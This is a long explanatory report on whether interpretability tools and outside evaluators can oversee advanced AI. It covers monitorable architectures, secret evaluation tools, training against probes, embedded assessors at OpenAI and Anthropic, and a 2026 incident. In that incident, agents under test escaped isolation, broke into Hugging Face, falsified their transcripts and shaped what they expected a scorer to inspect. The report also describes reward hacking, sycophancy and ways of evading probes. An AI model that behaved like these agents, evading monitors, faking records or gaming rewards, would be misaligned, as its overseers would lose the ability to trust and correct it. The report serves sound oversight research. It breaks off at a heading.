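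Probes already have this property. The proposal would make such readings a standard part of the model, available at every chosen layer and token, but the computing cost could be high. Scoring a vocabulary of *V* words from a vector of length *d* takes about *dV* multiplications, while an ordinary layer takes about 12*d*². The extra cost of reading a layer, as a fraction of the cost of running it, is therefore roughly

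*V* / (12*d*)

For Llama-3 8B, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and vectors of length 4,096, a more exact calculation gives an increase of about 241%. Reading one layer in ten would reduce that to about 24%. An overseer could also read only important tokens or use a smaller vocabulary.

The guarantee covers only what happens inside the network during a single run. An agent that can open files might find the stored readings and read them as ordinary text, so the developer would have to restrict access to them. Training leaves a larger gap because, as Tong and Yu point out, a developer could still train the model against the decoder's output. Their conclusions are theoretical, and they have not yet tested the design.

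### Architectures with signals that are hard to hide

*Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) instead proposes changing how the model works, so that it can't use a dangerous ability without leaving a trace. Text first passes through a general "commander" network. A router then sends each token to one or more modules, some of which specialize in subjects such as virology or hacking, and a final network combines the results. The overseer watches which modules the router selects, which takes much less compute than having another model read a long chain of thought.

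For this to work, the dangerous knowledge has to stay in its module. Watts and Sokol suggest labelling the training data by subject, sending virology texts through the virology module and limiting what the other modules learn from them. If that succeeds, a model that avoids the module to escape detection also loses most of its skill in virology, even if it knows exactly how the monitor works.

A virology module would also be active when a student asks about vaccines, so Watts and Sokol consider a combination of signals the most useful alarm, such as heavy use of the virology module together with activity in parts of the commander that specialize in deception or avoiding detection. If the alarm went off, the overseer could switch off the module, require permission for the model's next action or pass the conversation to a weaker model.

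Strategic reasoning will probably be harder to confine than virology, as Watts and Sokol acknowledge. A model might use its deception components innocently, for example to judge whether a website is trying to mislead it. In the J-space results, the patterns that current Claude models use for flexible reasoning also have unusually broad connections to the rest of the network. In some places, far more components read and write these patterns than ordinary ones. To keep planning in one place, training might have to work against these broad connections, which could make the model less capable.

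Developers would also have to build the separation in from the start, and nobody has tested this design at the scale of a leading model. Watts and Sokol propose experiments but report no results for the complete system. A convincing test would reward a model for solving dangerous problems without triggering the alarm, then measure how much of the ability had moved into the general modules. Checking that the virology module is active during virology questions would not be enough.

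## A proposal to keep interpretability tools with closed evaluators

Watts and Sokol would rebuild the model so that it can't hide a dangerous ability. An easier way to protect a tool is to keep it away from the developer. A developer who never sees a tool's readings can't deliberately train a model to improve them. This would largely secure the third premise of the argument for one-sided access, that nobody changes the system to suit the reading. Jono proposed this in *Closed-Source Evaluations*, published on 8 June 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. Jono calls the two-minute post "quick and dirty" and admits to not knowing the state of model evaluations at the time.

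### Telling the developer that a model failed, but not why

Jono compares interpretability tools to tripwires, which stop working once developers train models to avoid them. In Jono's view, the tools of 2024 failed under slight optimization pressure, so a developer who trained on a tool's output, even unknowingly, could become convinced that a dangerous model was safe.

Jono also argues that interpretability encourages trial and error by making each failure more informative. Engineers could send rockets to the Moon because they could recover from failures along the way. Jono expects AI developers to reach a point where they can't recover from a failure, and wants them to stop relying on trial and error before then. Jono also expects the research to speed up AI progress long before it can reliably detect deception, which would be a reason to keep it from developers even if none of them ever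 trained on the tools' readings.

Under the proposal, trustworthy evaluators would buy new tools as researchers invent them and use them only to test frontier models. They would tell the developer that a model had failed, but not what had failed. Ideally, they could also block the model's release. Developers would have to anticipate problems, and could no longer argue that a model is safe by citing tools they had trained it to satisfy. Evaluators would learn how well their tools predict what models do and which failures the tools miss.

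The commenter Bird Concept took no position on the proposal but suggested "eval test set" as a clearer name, and Jono agreed. In machine learning, a test set consists of examples that researchers keep out of training. A model that has already seen the questions can memorize the answers, so its score is a poor measure of how it would handle new ones. For the same reason, a probe is a fairer test if it wasn't used in training.

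The comparison also shows a weakness in the plan. A researcher who repeatedly checks the test score and adjusts the model is indirectly training on the test set, even without seeing the questions. Similarly, a developer can adjust a model in response to an evaluator who says only "fail".

### What a pass is worth after repeated tests

Suppose that half of all models have a serious fault, and that the evaluator's test misses 10% of the faulty models and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 of the 500 faulty ones pass, along with 475 of the 500 sound ones. The share of passing models that are faulty is

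50 / (50 + 475) ≈ 9.5%.

If the developer discards every model that fails and trains a new one from scratch, this share stays at 9.5% no matter how many fail. This assumes that each new model is as likely to be faulty as the last, and that the test's mistakes on different models are independent. Failures cost the developer money but don't make a pass less informative.

Now suppose the developer keeps the failed model, alters it in a way that changes the reading but not the fault, and submits it again, for up to ten tests in all. If the test has an independent 10% chance of missing the fault each time, it catches a faulty model ten times in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The other 65% pass at some point, as do practically all the sound models. The share of passing models that are faulty is now

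0.65 / (0.65 + 1) ≈ 39%.

This can happen even if the developer doesn't know why the model failed, because the proposal in Jono's post does not limit how often a developer can resubmit a model. If the evaluator allowed only one retest, the share would be about 16%.

The most important assumption is that the ten results are independent. A small alteration usually leaves most of a model's internals unchanged, so a tool that found the fault once would probably find it again. If the verdict never changed, the share would stay at 9.5%. But a developer who could see the readings would not have to rely on luck, and could push the share towards 50%, where every model passes and the test is worthless. Secrecy makes it harder to choose alterations that work.

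The calculation also assumes that alterations never repair the fault. The table shows the results if some do, assuming that repaired models stay sound. The last three rows allow up to ten tests.

| What the developer does after a failure | Faulty models that pass with the fault | Passing models that are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Discards the model and trains a new one | 10% | 9.5% |
| Changes only the reading | 65% | 39% |
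| Alters the model, repairing the fault one time in ten | 46% | 25% |
| Alters the model, repairing the fault half the time | 18% | 9% |

If half of the repairs work, retesting is as safe as starting again and much cheaper. When an evaluator explains a failure, the developer is more likely to make a real repair, but can also more easily change the tool's reading without fixing the problem. Whether the explanation does more good than harm depends on how the developer uses it.

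### Whether developers should train on readings at all

Goodfire wants to use interpretability to guide training while it happens, which Jono would prevent. The company's *Intentional Design* describes training as an expensive lottery ticket, because developers choose the data and the objective and learn only afterwards what kind of model they have made. Goodfire's first demonstration of its approach, *Features as Rewards* (2026), used probes as a source of reward to reduce hallucinations, and the company reported that the probes still worked as monitors afterwards.

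Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more widely for Goodfire in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3.5-9B on number puzzles and told it not to open a file that contained the target number. Within ten updates of ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100%. The researchers then reduced the reward when the model's activations matched a pattern associated with cheating. The model almost stopped opening the file, and by the end of training it solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly.

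The effect carried over to chess puzzles the model had not trained on. Versions trained with the penalty opened a forbidden file of answers in at most 0.4% of attempts, compared with 99% for the version trained without it. A simpler remedy, discarding every attempt in which the model opened the file, worked in only one of three training runs.

Guiding training in this way is most useful when developers can't find the cause of a problem in the data. After a stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers, the open model OLMo 3 gave in more often when users challenged its answers. A language model judge found signs of sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the examples, and more often in the worse answers than the better ones. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs reduced the problem only slightly. Fel and colleagues instead penalized the model for relying on its internal representation of sycophancy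 when it learned to prefer one answer over another. This stopped the behaviour from increasing and preserved the model's gains from that stage. Under Jono's plan, a developer would not have the tool needed to do this.

Goodfire's founders and some outside researchers have high hopes for this work. In Harry Booth's TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Goodfire's chief scientist Tom McGrath predicts that it will be one of the biggest advances in alignment technology so far, if it scales and developers can overcome any loss of monitorability. Naomi Saphra of Boston University thinks that it could be a breakthrough, but that its use will depend partly on how much human work it takes to identify and interpret the relevant patterns. FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* expresses similar hope for deception detectors,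 if they hold up under adversarial pressure.

Critics call training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", because a model trained against a monitor may learn to pass its checks without behaving better. Satya Benson argues in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* that optimization pressure eventually degrades any interpretability technique. One reply notes that some of Goodfire's methods select which parts of a training update to apply instead of penalizing "bad thoughts", though its writer isn't sure that the difference matters. Another commenter thinks that some ways of connecting interpretability readings to rewards would make things worse but others could be good. As a good example, the commenter gives human compassion, which they say seems to depend on a similar internal reward and doesn't fade with age.

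Neel Nanda makes a narrower defence in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that the technique could plausibly be very helpful and that it would be a mistake not to do the research needed to find out, but he doesn't claim that using the technique on frontier models would do more good than harm. He doubts that frontier developers will adopt it soon, because they would have to change highly optimized training systems. A reader of the post asked why they couldn't simply add it in the later stages of training.

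The puzzle experiment provides some evidence on Benson's prediction. Fel and colleagues measured each probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on forbidden and permitted actions, so guessing scores 50%. When training could lower the penalty by directly changing the activations the probe used, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%. When the penalty only affected which attempts earned a high reward, its accuracy was still 87–90%. The original probe had degraded, as Benson would expect, but a new probe trained on the finished model reached 97–98% in both cases, so the information the original probe had used was still there.

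Training a new probe requires examples whose correct labels are known. The researchers had such examples because a log recorded whether the model opened the file. An overseer looking for lies may have no such record, and then could not retrain the probe or notice that it had stopped working. According to Booth, the models in these experiments were also only about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Fel expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, but he and his colleagues leave open whether their mostly favourable results on monitoring will hold at that scale.

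As a compromise, developers could train with some tools while evaluators keep others in reserve, much as researchers separate training data from test data. But the reserved tools may not be independent of the ones used in training. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues trained models to be less harmful by penalizing a probe's score at layer 19. Existing probes for harmfulness became less accurate from about layer 6 onwards, even though the probes at other layers had not been used in training. A secret probe that closely resembled the developer's own could fail in the same way. Evaluators would therefore want tools that work on different principles, and would need to know how the developer had used its own tools.

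### The costs of keeping the tools secret

If evaluators don't publish their tools, other researchers can't check them. Transluce, an organisation that builds open-source tools for studying AI, argues that outsiders should be able to validate auditing tools. It also argues that companies can't be the main judges of their own systems, which supports Jono, whose evaluators would be independent of the developers. The objection about outside validation is harder to answer. Karvonen and colleagues tested three kinds of tool that had seemed helpful in earlier studies and found that they didn't improve predictions. If an evaluator kept its tools secret, it might never learn that they had the same weakness.

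Openness also lets people dispute a result before anyone depends on it. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published an essay arguing that neural networks seem opaque largely because of bad tools. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, but he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Nanda objected that understanding some of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture, since neurons might do something dangerous in combination. Public criticism like this is especially valuable when a finding attracts attention from people like Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who took a particular interest in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

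Evaluators could let others test their tools without publishing them. An independent laboratory could give the evaluators models with planted faults and publish the evaluators' error rates. Jono expects the evaluators to learn from real cases too, but they would learn less from the models they stopped. False alarms are hard to detect because nobody finds out whether a flagged model would have caused harm if it is never released.

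Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to fix faults. The natural language autoencoder's references to Russian led Anthropic to badly translated training examples. If an evaluator had reported only that Opus 4.6 failed, Anthropic would have had much less information for finding the cause. An evaluator could report that the model sometimes answers English prompts in Russian without disclosing the reading or the tool that produced it. Jono accepts the need to balance protecting the techniques with earning prestige through detailed warnings, and cites intelligence agencies as proof that organisations can do this.

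The case for secrecy is stronger if models learn to use published methods. In November 2026 Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at MIT, and collaborators reported that GPT-6 Astra had worked out from another model's weights alone that the model played the video game Pong. The models Astra examined were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez of Oxford University told the Hindustan Times, in *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, that Astra probably had this ability only because it had trained on earlier experiments by people. If this expert's guess is right, models are already learning to read other models from published interpretability research. Closing the research now would keep new tools out of future training data, but it wouldn't remove the methods already published.

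Evaluators who run their secret tools on the developer's computers also risk letting the developer observe or copy them. They could use their own computers instead, but then the developer would have to hand over the model's weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls for protecting both sides and concludes that current arrangements do especially little to protect evaluators. It considers cryptography and specialized hardware as possible solutions, which would ideally let an evaluator's program examine the weights without either side seeing the other's secrets.

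### Whether evaluators could enforce a failure

Even a perfect secret test would achieve little if developers could ignore the result. Another commenter on Jono's post, mesaoptimizer, doubted that evaluators had enough power even to state openly that a frontier model had failed, and thought this would require regulation "with serious teeth". Jono suggests that evaluators could start by building a record of correct warnings. The warnings would have to be specific enough for others to check later, which is difficult if the evaluators never reveal what failed.

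Evaluators also depend on developers for access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often have limited access to models, limited information and little time. An evaluator that can only send prompts can't use a probe, even one it has kept secret. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it.

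The tools could also be hard to buy. According to Booth, investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February 2026, and the company publishes its research freely while renting its tools to AI developers. Such a company would lose customers if it sold only to evaluators. OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, and few evaluators could match such an offer. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI chose Goodfire in November as one of four outside assessors, so the same company could both supply a developer with tools and judge its models.

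Jono leaves open how to monitor the evaluators, but bets that it would be easier than building tools that can withstand optimization. Barring evaluators from owning shares in developers or selling to them would address the most obvious conflicts of interest. But the evaluators would then need another source of funding, and without legal powers they would still need the developers' permission to test anything.

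## OpenAI's embedded assessments of 2026: outside evaluators inside the developer

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would study its unreleased models from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, Transluce and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models. This is almost the opposite of Jono's plan for closed evaluators, because one of the four writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

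The programme followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the programme supports the company's commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and six technology companies.

### What the four assessors do

The table summarizes OpenAI's descriptions of the work, which Zvi quotes at length in a newsletter on AI.

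| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, records of training interventions, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, some researchers |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Internal models and systems |
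| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints from that run, transcripts from training and evaluations, monitoring records |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Selected models, the evaluations and their results, safety case documents, some researchers |

Only Goodfire's task centres on reading model internals. Its researchers will have access to internal signals from training and will look for problems that conventional monitoring may miss, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*.

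METR will run checkpoints and collect samples of what they write. That may amount to black-box access, though to models that nobody outside OpenAI could otherwise query. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitors, but they have not agreed on its scope. Transluce builds interpretability tools, but its job here is to examine OpenAI's tests rather than the models' activations.

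Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. Examining activations could help most with the fourth claim, because GPT-6 Astra has greater control over its chain of thought. Apollo will have tools and compute for its own experiments and might be able to train a probe, but OpenAI's description doesn't commit it to using one.

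### Who can publish the findings

OpenAI used to keep more control over what outside testers published. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required testers to get written approval before publishing and treated anything they created with an unreleased model as confidential. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

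A pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026 gave outsiders more access but still limited what they could tell the public. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several vulnerabilities in it. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so.

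Apollo's terms for the new programme are better. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

Another rule covers what employees say. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety check before using a model internally. Apollo can publish this if it can confirm it independently, for example from records, or if OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the assessment.

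The terms differ for the other assessors. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire has the clearest mandate to read activations but one of the vaguest commitments to publish. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and it will publish some of what it learns as the work progresses.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants developers to have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security hole that attackers could use. But the published report may then describe a fault the developer says it has fixed, and readers need to know whether the assessor checked the fix. After the summer pilot, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, and the two assessors said they had not verified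 the patches.

### From a reading to a repair

To see what OpenAI could do with Goodfire's findings, suppose Goodfire is monitoring a training run in which an agent learns to fix faulty programs. A probe for reward hacking gives high scores on 80 of the 1,000 practice tasks. Goodfire tells OpenAI's researchers, who read the transcripts and find that in those tasks the agent can open a file containing the expected answers. They remove the file and training continues.

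This repairs a fault while preserving the evaluator's advantage, because the researchers used the reading to decide where to look but the agent's reward never depended on it. They could also justify the repair without mentioning the probe, since a test shouldn't include its own answers. Ai2, the research institute behind the OLMo models, describes a real example in which Goodfire traced a model's unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes.

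If OpenAI's researchers instead subtracted the probe's score from the agent's reward, they would be training against the probe and would lose that advantage. Trying five repairs and keeping the one with the lowest probe scores would apply the same pressure less directly, as does resubmitting a failed model. They could avoid this by choosing the repair that leaves the agent cheating least often, as judged from transcripts.

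Even a sound repair changes what a low score means. If 100 of the 1,000 tasks were faulty and the probe found 80, then 20 faulty tasks remain after the repair, and the probe detects none of them. The training run is much better, but the lack of flags shows only that the faults the probe can find are gone. Finding the other 20 requires a different method, such as METR's search through transcripts, if METR and Goodfire study the same run.

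Apollo may be able to find out how OpenAI used the readings, because it will see records of training interventions. If the records showed that the probe's scores had affected the reward, Apollo would know to give little weight to low scores afterwards. In its review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) counted it as a positive sign that OpenAI had refrained from training against the chain of thought. OpenAI could likewise commit to not training against Goodfire's readings, or at least against one set of probes reserved for assessment.

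Goodfire has a commercial interest in OpenAI finding its work useful. Zvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. IT之家 reports that after OpenAI explored buying Goodfire, its managers concluded that the company could be worth more as an independent business selling to several developers. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. These interests don't make Goodfire's readings wrong, and a supplier that helps OpenAI find faults is valuable. But a supplier that reports mainly to the developer does a different job from an auditor who reports to the public.

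### Altman's promise of employee-like access

In September, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation.

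These limits matter even for an evaluator with excellent interpretability tools. A probe can't show whether someone selected a checkpoint because it scored well on that probe. A researcher on the project might know, or might have mentioned it in a message to a colleague. Apollo's terms would make it difficult for an employee to raise such a concern in confidence.

Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had recently fired Korbak and two other safety researchers. According to Zvi, the stated reason was that they had improperly shared information while working with outsiders. Whether or not the firings were justified, they could make other employees more cautious about talking to the assessors.

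Some critics object to what the assessors will study. METR will look at one training run, although its own October proposal was for a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges the difference in a footnote. Zvi adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what assessors investigate and sets different terms for each. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Apollo Research itself wrote in October that embedded evaluators need persistent, deep access to verify claims about scheming, but the pilot lasts only four months.

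OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, says the access is deep and covers the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims. The programme gives outsiders material they rarely see, such as training data and checkpoints from an unfinished run. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why access is narrower than Altman promised, since Anthropic had agreed to more generous terms a month earlier.

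### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Altman made his promise in response to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who committed his company to embedded evaluators in a September essay. Six days later, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as people who can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions that shape it and speak directly to employees. This access lets them verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments, the task Zvi finds missing at OpenAI.

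On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR such access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. If those teams use interpretability tools, METR should be able to use them too.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of outside assessment:

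- Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.
- Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission.
- METR, so far the only evaluator at the highest level, has close to an employee's access and can also publish without permission.

Anthropic can have METR remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR can tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it considers the removal justified. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. By contrast, Apollo needs an attestation or independent evidence before it can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it.

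Anthropic compares this to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, objects that large banks have whole teams of inspectors with decades of established practice. He expects the six METR employees to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

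Anthropic acknowledges that there is also no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, yet Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. An evaluator with a large joint project at stake may find it harder to publish a damaging report, even if it owns no shares and doesn't need permission to do so.

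### How much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues made the general case for this kind of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* before any of these programmes existed. Auditors who can only send prompts have to guess which ones will make a model fail. With white-box access, they can calculate how small changes to an input affect the model's output and use this to search for failures more efficiently.

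Casper and colleagues also argue for "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. This helps auditors trace a fault to its source and check how the developer reached its conclusions. They suggest that auditors could work through restricted interfaces or in secure facilities, under legal agreements, to protect trade secrets. OpenAI's programme resembles the secure-facility option, with a secure on-site environment and rules on conflicts of interest.

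Most of what OpenAI has offered is outside-the-box access, which may be more useful at present than access to activations. In the hidden-objective game, agents did well just by searching the right training data. Apollo could therefore learn more from training data and intervention records than from a probe. This might change if developers' models stop writing out their reasoning, or if interpretability tools get better.

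*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues for starting from the black-box minimum, which balances the need for evidence with the protection of trade secrets, data privacy, efficiency and consistency across auditors. Broader access can make each of these harder to protect. For example, if assessors see different documents and are permitted different interviews, their conclusions about two companies are difficult to compare. Developers also worry that embedded staff could take secrets to a rival.

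The paper decides how much further access to grant by treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a claim, such as "this model meets the standard", and asks what evidence could show it to be false. Prompts would largely be enough to test Apollo's second claim, that demanding tests do not bring out subversion. If 1,000 independent tests produced no subversion, the auditor could be 95% confident that the rate in similar situations was below about 0.3%. But over ten million internal tasks, that limit would still allow up to about 30,000 acts of subversion. The tests are also weak evidence about real use if the model recognizes them as tests.

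Apollo's third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, is about past events. No number of new prompts could settle it, so Apollo needs records of what the models did. For the first claim, it needs records of what training rewarded. Deciding access by what each claim requires supports giving Apollo much more than black-box access, but it doesn't show that every assessor needs activations or that an assessor of one narrow claim needs the company's Slack messages. But an evaluator looking for problems that nobody has yet turned into a claim can't say in advance which documents will matter, which is the best reason for employee-like access.

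### What evaluators may want to keep private

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* points out that evaluators have secrets to protect, such as their test questions, although discussions of access usually concern the developer's secrets. An interpretability tool that an evaluator wants to hold in reserve needs the same protection as those questions.

Working inside the developer makes this protection hard to get. In the summer pilot, OpenAI staff accompanied the METR and Redwood researchers on site, and the researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. METR likewise uses Anthropic's hardware when it works at Anthropic. These rules help keep model weights and business secrets from leaking, but they also expose the evaluator's tools to copying. Even if nobody intends to copy anything, a security log could preserve an evaluator's test prompts,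 which might then end up in a later training run.

Until cryptography or specialized hardware can protect both sides, the order in which evaluators use their tools can provide some protection. An evaluator could share one set of probes with the developer during training and use another only after the developer has chosen a final model. Readings from the second set could not have influenced that choice, even if the developer saw them all. But the developer could learn from them when training its next model, so the evaluator would need new probes for each release or a binding agreement that the developer would delete the old ones.

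## The Hugging Face investigation and the limits on human use of the tools

The fourth premise of the argument for one-sided access is that the overseer can turn a probe's readings into correct decisions. Keeping the probe secret protects the readings but does not ensure this. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a good test of the premise, because the investigators had unusually full records and still struggled to interpret them.

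In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test would score them.

### What the investigators had

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher worked at OpenAI for about six days over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and raw chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

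METR could not query the model that ran about 95% of the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the other 5%. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use it either. METR therefore had less than black-box access, and could not put a fresh copy of the model in an agent's position, change one detail and see whether the copy still joined the attack.

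The transcripts were also incomplete at first. By the end of the first visit, OpenAI had provided about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied a much larger set, and on the third visit the investigators found the writers of all but one of 100 messages in it. They did not learn until that visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

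METR had hoped to answer more questions than it could in six days. The Decoder reports that METR estimates a full investigation could take weeks or months. It would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered neither question.

### Whether anyone read the model's internals

*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) argues that the main model looked unreadable because nobody had read it. Henry searched METR's 91 pages and OpenAI's 51 for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none of them.

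METR's methods appendix describes text searches, classifications by a language model and reconstructed timestamps, but no tool that reads activations. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI lists chain-of-thought monitoring as its way of increasing visibility. Neither report appears to describe a reading of the model's internals, but a word search could miss a description that uses other terms, and OpenAI removed some details from METR's report to protect its intellectual property. The evidence therefore doesn't rule out that someone at OpenAI took such a reading.

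Activations would have added little on some points. For example, many agents wrote in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task and then carried on, so investigators didn't need a probe to find out that the agents knew this.

Interpretability tools could have added more where the written record was doubtful. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small tests, but the investigators could not rule out having missed better forgeries. The agents also wrote very little about hiding from people, which could mean that they didn't intend to hide or that they didn't write the intention down. A probe for deception might have helped to distinguish the two.

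To take such readings afterwards, an investigator needs either saved activations or the model's weights to run the transcripts through it again. METR had neither. Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same text and reading its activations, but accepts that this would be only a proxy. The readings would show how a different model represents the agents' words, which could help to find suspicious passages but would be weak evidence of what the agents intended.

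The incident also provides some evidence for keeping tools away from the overseen system. The agents had read a published paper about their test and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI had not implemented that check, but the agents still worked hard to change what they thought the scorer would see. METR found no sign that they tried to manipulate their chains of thought, which they seemed to think the scorer would ignore. Their guess about the overseer's methods determined which evidence they tried to corrupt. If they had expected a probe, they might have tried to evade it too.

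It is unclear whether they would have found any. Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues, who reduced a probe's recall (the share of real cases it catches) to zero, but only with access to the probe or control over the model's training. One-sided access is supposed to deny both.

### Warnings that did not stop the run

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble weeks before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the unsanctioned message board and gaining internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. According to OpenAI, the responders correctly traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation that were using a shared service to communicate. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the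 evaluation.

The fourth premise failed here, although no interpretability was involved. The tool detected something real and people identified the source, but they misjudged its importance. OpenAI paused some evaluations in early July after the agents' activity caused an outage, then resumed them on 7 July. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication.

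OpenAI also says, in a passage Henry quotes, that its current chain-of-thought monitor, which was not running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This alert might well have worked better than the one in June, because an agent's written plan is easier to understand than a pattern of network traffic. But the extra day would have helped only if someone had decided to stop the run.

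### How many alarms people can review

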